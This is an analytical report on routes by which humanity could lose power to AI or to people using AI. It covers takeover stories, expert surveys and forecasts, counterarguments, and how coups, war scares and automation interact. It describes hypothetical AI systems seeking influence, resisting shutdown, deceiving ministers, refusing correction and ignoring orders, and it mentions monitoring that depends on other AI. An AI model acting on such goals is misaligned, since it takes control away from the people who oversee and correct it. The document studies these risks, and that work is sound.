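| Route | Who ends up with the power | How fast | Does anyone intend it? | Would aligned AI prevent it? | How visible is it? | When does it become irreversible? |
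|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI | One AI system, or several | Days to months | Perhaps the AI | Mostly | Hard to see from outside the company | When nobody can overcome the AI's lead |
| Influence-seeking AI | AI systems | Years of good service, then a sudden break | The AI | Yes | Hidden until a crisis | When people can't recover from a mass failure of automation |
| Automated firms and agencies | Systems that pursue proxy goals | Years to decades | No | Disputed | Official figures look good | When firms can supply and defend themselves, or at no clear moment |
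| Gradual disempowerment | AI-run institutions, or their owners | Decades | No | Not by itself | Open, but easy to mistake for progress | When people have no leverage left over the economy or the state |
| AI-enabled coup | A few people | Days, or years for an elected leader | Yes | No, unless it also refuses illegal orders | The plot is hidden, the coup obvious | When loyal machines have replaced everyone who could refuse |
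| A rival's lead | Another state or company | Months to years | Yes | No | Partly, because AI is hard to count | When the lead is decisive |
| Emulations | Copies of a few people | Perhaps a few years | Rarely | No | Obvious | When emulations run the courts and the police |
| War or terrorism | Nobody | Hours to years | Attackers intend harm, but rarely the whole loss | No | Obvious | When survivors can't rebuild |

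Aligning AI would help most against self-improving and influence-seeking systems. It would help less against gradual disempowerment, which can happen even if AI follows its designers' intentions, as EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* also notes. An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly could still make that owner impossible to resist.

### Seven stories of AI takeover

In 2021 Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven well-known stories of AI takeover on three variables. The first is speed, meaning whether AI abilities suddenly improve much faster than past progress would suggest. The second is whether one system takes over or many do. The third is the kind of misalignment. An AI might faithfully pursue a badly chosen target, which researchers call outer misalignment, or pick up some unrelated goal during training, which they call inner misalignment.

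| Story | Sudden jump? | Systems that take over | What is wrong with the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes | One | Bad target or unrelated goal |
| Flash economy | Yes | Several | Bad target |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | No | Many | Target fairly close to what people want |
| Christiano's 2021 story | No | Many | Target somewhat further away |
| Production Web | No | Many | Target further away still |
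| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | No | Many | Unrelated goal |
| Soft takeoff | No | One | Either |

In the last story, from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, many AI systems are already at work across the economy when one of them buys more computing power, improves itself faster than the rest and eventually defeats all opposition. Whether this could happen depends on whether copying speeds up along with research. If AI makes research 100 times faster but rivals copy ideas no faster than they do today, a one-year lead could amount to a century of progress at today's pace. If copying speeds up just as much, getting a year ahead would be as hard as getting a century ahead is now.

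Part 1 of *What failure looks like*, Christiano's later story and the Production Web differ mainly in how bad the target is. Clarke and Martin thought a worse target would make people lose control sooner but cause more accidents beforehand. They guessed that the systems in part 1 might have an even chance of leaving some people alive, though mostly powerless, but they expected everyone to die in the Production Web.

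The deadliest slow stories are the hardest to explain, because people would have to see accident after accident and keep installing the systems, which makes sense only if competition is extremely fierce. A fast story doesn't require that assumption, since people have no time to respond. But it does require an AI that can seize power starting with almost no resources, whereas the systems in a slow story already run factories and handle money.

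Governments have held back from using nuclear weapons in wars where the weapons might have helped them, but the world kept burning fossil fuels after the first plausible evidence of climate change in the 1960s. People will probably treat AI more like fossil fuels if the profits come early and the damage comes late and falls on others.

In a follow-up, Martin considered how well quick repairs would work on misaligned AI. If they always worked, people could correct each system as they went along. If they never worked, repeated accidents might persuade governments to stop. The worst case is probably in between, where repairs succeed for years, people trust AI with more and more, and then the repairs fail on a system too powerful to stop.

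Clarke and Martin's definition of takeover leaves out dictators, rival states, emulations, wars that nobody wins and slow losses to obedient AI. Their three variables don't cover intent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes intent, and classes gradual loss of control as an unintended process involving many AI systems. In its account, the process starts with AI that is good at many tasks. People want such AI, so most precautions have to come later, such as making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

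### What researchers expected in 2020

In August 2020 Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide 100% among five scenarios and "other" according to how likely they thought each was.

| Scenario | Average probability, given a catastrophe |
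|---|---|
| One hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| Influence-seeking AI systems fail catastrophically | 16% |
| AI systems pursue easily measured goals | 18% |
| War made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse | 26% for the two together |
| Other | 25% |

The median respondent gave the three AI takeover scenarios a total of 50%. No scenario was clearly ahead, but respondents disagreed about which were likely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Their median confidence in their answers was low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

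These figures don't show how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thought the overall chance was 10% and gave the hostile AI scenario 16% would put that scenario's probability at 1.6%. If they thought the overall chance was 50%, it would be 8%.

The survey had other limits. Its definition of a catastrophe was broad enough to include a disaster that better use of AI would have prevented. Its categories could overlap, and it had no separate categories for coups or gradual disempowerment. The respondents had also chosen to work on these risks. The survey is now mostly useful as a record of what this group thought before ChatGPT. Even then, 69% had become less worried about the hostile-AI scenario since entering the field, perhaps because other scenarios had come to seem more likely to happen first.

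### Surveys and forecasts since 2025

Later surveys used different questions, so they can't show how answers have changed since 2020. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, first if governments and companies added no new precautions and then if they took cost-effective ones.

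| Risk | No new precautions | Cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | About 17% | 7% |

The experts expected precautions to cut the risk from competition by more than half, but the risk from concentrated power by only about 40%. One expert argued that the organisations that build AI are often best placed to profit from it, which is hard to change by technical means. But the differences between risks are uncertain. The 95% interval for the risk from concentrated power without new precautions runs from 12% to 25%.

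The threshold for a catastrophe was also low compared with a permanent loss of power. A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and humanity could survive many such losses. Concentration of power included unequal wealth as well as anything like a coup.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a much higher threshold. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. These are the median answers.

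| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

"Rapid" means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The rapid column now deserves more weight, at least for mental work, because the AI time horizons that METR measures are growing so fast.

Deaths are a poor measure of disempowerment, since people could lose all their influence without anyone dying. Another of the Institute's questions is more relevant. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Elected leaders could bring this about with or without AI, so the forecast is only a rough guide to the risk of AI-enabled coups.

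Specialists in existential risk give higher numbers. Organisers of a meeting in February 2026 published answers from 59 attendees, whose median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Forty-three of them wanted more work on how people might use AI to seize power. One critic objected that the organisers had mostly invited people with similar views, and that widely read memos for the meeting had promoted this priority. Attendees may also have wanted more work on this problem because it is neglected, rather than because they thought it the most likely one.

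Individual estimates are even harder to compare. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people who give a probability of "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

Most AI researchers do not name loss of human power as their main worry about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI. Malicious use came first, at 10.6%. Alignment and control came up in 4.0% of answers, concentration of power in 3.9%, existential risk in 3.4% and disempowerment in 1.0%. Because the question was open, the answers show what researchers think of first, and one who answered "fraud" might still consider an AI takeover fairly likely.

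Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find the beliefs behind these differences. Their answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, which people could switch off if it misbehaved. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and gain control. More than three-quarters of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

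The respondents who worried least were also the least familiar with the arguments. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind influence-seeking. Field suggests that explaining such concepts would improve the debate. That may be true, but the survey can't show whether learning the arguments made people worry, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme.

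In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. That view is much harder to defend now that AI does a substantial part of the research at leading companies. But no survey can settle how likely each route is. Casper and Mindermann still describe assessing loss-of-control risks as more prediction than empirical science.

### Gaps in the case for AI takeover

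The usual case for expecting an AI takeover has three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad for people, and the systems will be able to achieve them. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, finds gaps in all three. She also describes what the world might look like if each gap mattered, so readers can compare some of the doubts with events since.

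| Grace's doubt | What we might see if it is right | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI may pursue goals only weakly | Most demand is for systems that turn an input into an output | Companies sell agents widely, but nobody has shown that these have stable long-term goals |
| AI's values may be close enough to ours | People mostly get the values they train for | Training that explains reasons carries over fairly well, and narrow training does not |
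| A clever system is still no match for a whole society | AI does a tiny share of the world's thinking at first | Probably still true of the world, but no longer of research at AI companies |
| AI may lack money, rights and trust | Owners keep the proceeds and people stay suspicious | Owners keep the proceeds, but people delegate more each month |

Grace's argument about values answers an older worry that human values are fragile. If a designer left out our dislike of boredom, an AI might fill the future with one pleasant moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that a face without a nose looks badly wrong too, yet AI trained on photographs doesn't leave out noses. This is a good reason to think that AI can learn what people value. But Ngo points out that a dangerous AI might understand human values very well and still not care about them.

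On the third step, Grace argues that people owe most of their power to society. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. So a single AI somewhat cleverer than a person should not be able to outdo humanity's weapons research.

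This works well against a lone system but less well against a company that can run thousands of copies. Grace accepts that the total amount of AI thinking matters, and imagines people having decades to get used to power-seeking AI before it does most of the world's thinking. That timeline looks optimistic given how fast Claude's share of Anthropic's research has grown.

Grace also points out that the three-step argument seems to prove too much, because it would apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from the public's, can do far more than any individual, and seek power, but they haven't destroyed the world. One answer is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, quit or talk to journalists. In Flint's terms, these people are human building-blocks, and a fully automated corporation would have none. The comparison is therefore much less reassuring about the Production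 Web than about today's companies.

Grace concludes that AI is reasonable to worry about, but doesn't see how anyone could think an existential catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely. That still seems right about takeover by AI. But most of the gaps don't make the other routes less plausible, and some make them more so. For example, if AI systems have no ambitions and their owners receive everything they earn, a few owners could become extremely powerful.

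### Will AI spread slowly?

The best-known general argument for calm is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as earlier technologies did, with people still in control. They think power to change the world is what matters, and that technology has so far increased people's power. Flint starts from a similar view, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gain to last.

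Inventing a method is only the first stage of this process, and each stage takes time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan gives the example of language models. Companies turn the models into products such as code editors, individuals begin to make simple apps with them, and people only later adapt their lives and work to what has become possible.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor found that, of about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people, for example by predicting who will commit a crime, most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but people used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

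Learning from the real world is also slow. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn from unlimited crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever progress requires experiments on people or institutions.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most eager users set the pace of adoption. A hospital may take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but its doctors can open a chatbot today, and in one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The paper also points out that teenagers learn to drive within months, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take two decades, and AI might come to learn as efficiently as people do. That is possible, but the example of teenagers doesn't show when it would happen.

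The most important point in the reply is that the AI Futures Project is mainly worried about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its own models immediately, and if they speed up research enough, slow adoption elsewhere won't prevent an intelligence explosion.

So far, both sides have been partly right. Adoption inside AI companies has been extremely fast, but layoffs across the US economy have barely changed.

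The routes require different amounts of AI adoption. Gradual disempowerment requires AI to replace people almost everywhere, so slow adoption would delay it and give governments time to respond. An executive who wanted to build secret loyalties into AI would need adoption in only one company, at least at first. Slow adoption elsewhere could even widen the gap between those who have advanced AI and everyone else.

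Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep AI under control without solving alignment. The evidence is mixed. People regained control after the July incident at OpenAI, but people at Anthropic read only a tiny fraction of the activity that monitors flag, so control there already depends heavily on other AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's website, AI as Normal Technology, warned readers not to adopt its view just because one new model, GPT-5, had disappointed them. By the same reasoning, one impressive model would be a poor reason to abandon the view, but a year of rapid automation inside the leading companies is better evidence against it.

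### How one route leads to another

Surveys usually ask people to divide their probability among separate scenarios, but a real loss of power might involve several. For example, an AI company in country A might start improving its models much faster than anyone else. Country B, expecting to be helpless within two years, might threaten to attack while it still can. A's government might then hurriedly replace most of its soldiers with robots, without settling whether the robots should obey the law or the president when the two conflict.

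By now AI does so much of the work that a general strike would barely slow the economy. The president loses an election but refuses to leave, and robots clear protesters from the streets. The new regime closes the courts and dismisses the independent auditors, so nobody outside the president's circle can inspect the robots' software. Five years later, the robots ignore an order from the president.

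AI systems end up with the power, but they get it through a research lead, a threat of war, an economy that no longer needs its workers, and a coup. A respondent in the 2020 survey could reasonably have counted this as either misuse or influence-seeking AI.

Some invented probabilities show why the links matter. Suppose there is a 30% chance over ten years that a war scare leads A to automate its army in a hurry. A coup has a 20% chance of succeeding if that happens and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The chance of an AI takeover is 25% after a successful coup and 2% without one.

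| | War scare possible | Treaty prevents the war scare |
|---|---|---|
| Army automated in a hurry | 30% | 0% |
| Successful coup | 6.7% | 1% |
| AI takeover | 3.5% | 2.2% |

The treaty does nothing to make AI safer, but it cuts the risk of an AI takeover by more than a third because nearly half of all AI takeovers in the first column follow a coup. Someone who studied only coups would therefore underestimate the treaty's value, and someone who studied only AI takeover might never consider a treaty.

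Not every coup would end in an AI takeover. In a discussion of Forethought's work, one commenter pointed out that if the AI did hand power to the plotters, this would be some evidence that alignment was working, though everyone else would still lose power.

A small accidental disaster might frighten governments into acting, or it might damage the institutions they would need in order to act. For example, if an AI adviser misled ministers into a ruinous policy, the government might lose some of the public's trust just when it most needed support for strict rules.

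Safeguards can conflict too. Merging AI projects makes theft harder but a coup easier, and surveillance that catches terrorists would also help a dictator. The hardest conflict may be over obedience. An AI that always does what its operator says is less likely to take over, but it would carry out a coup if told to. An AI that refuses illegal orders protects against a coup, but it has to judge what is legal, and it might wrongly refuse to let engineers correct it.

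Developers could reduce this conflict by training AI to refuse to help with a crime but never to resist being switched off. Plotters might then switch off every system that refused and install obedient ones. To prevent that, someone the plotters could not dismiss would have to control which replacements were installed.
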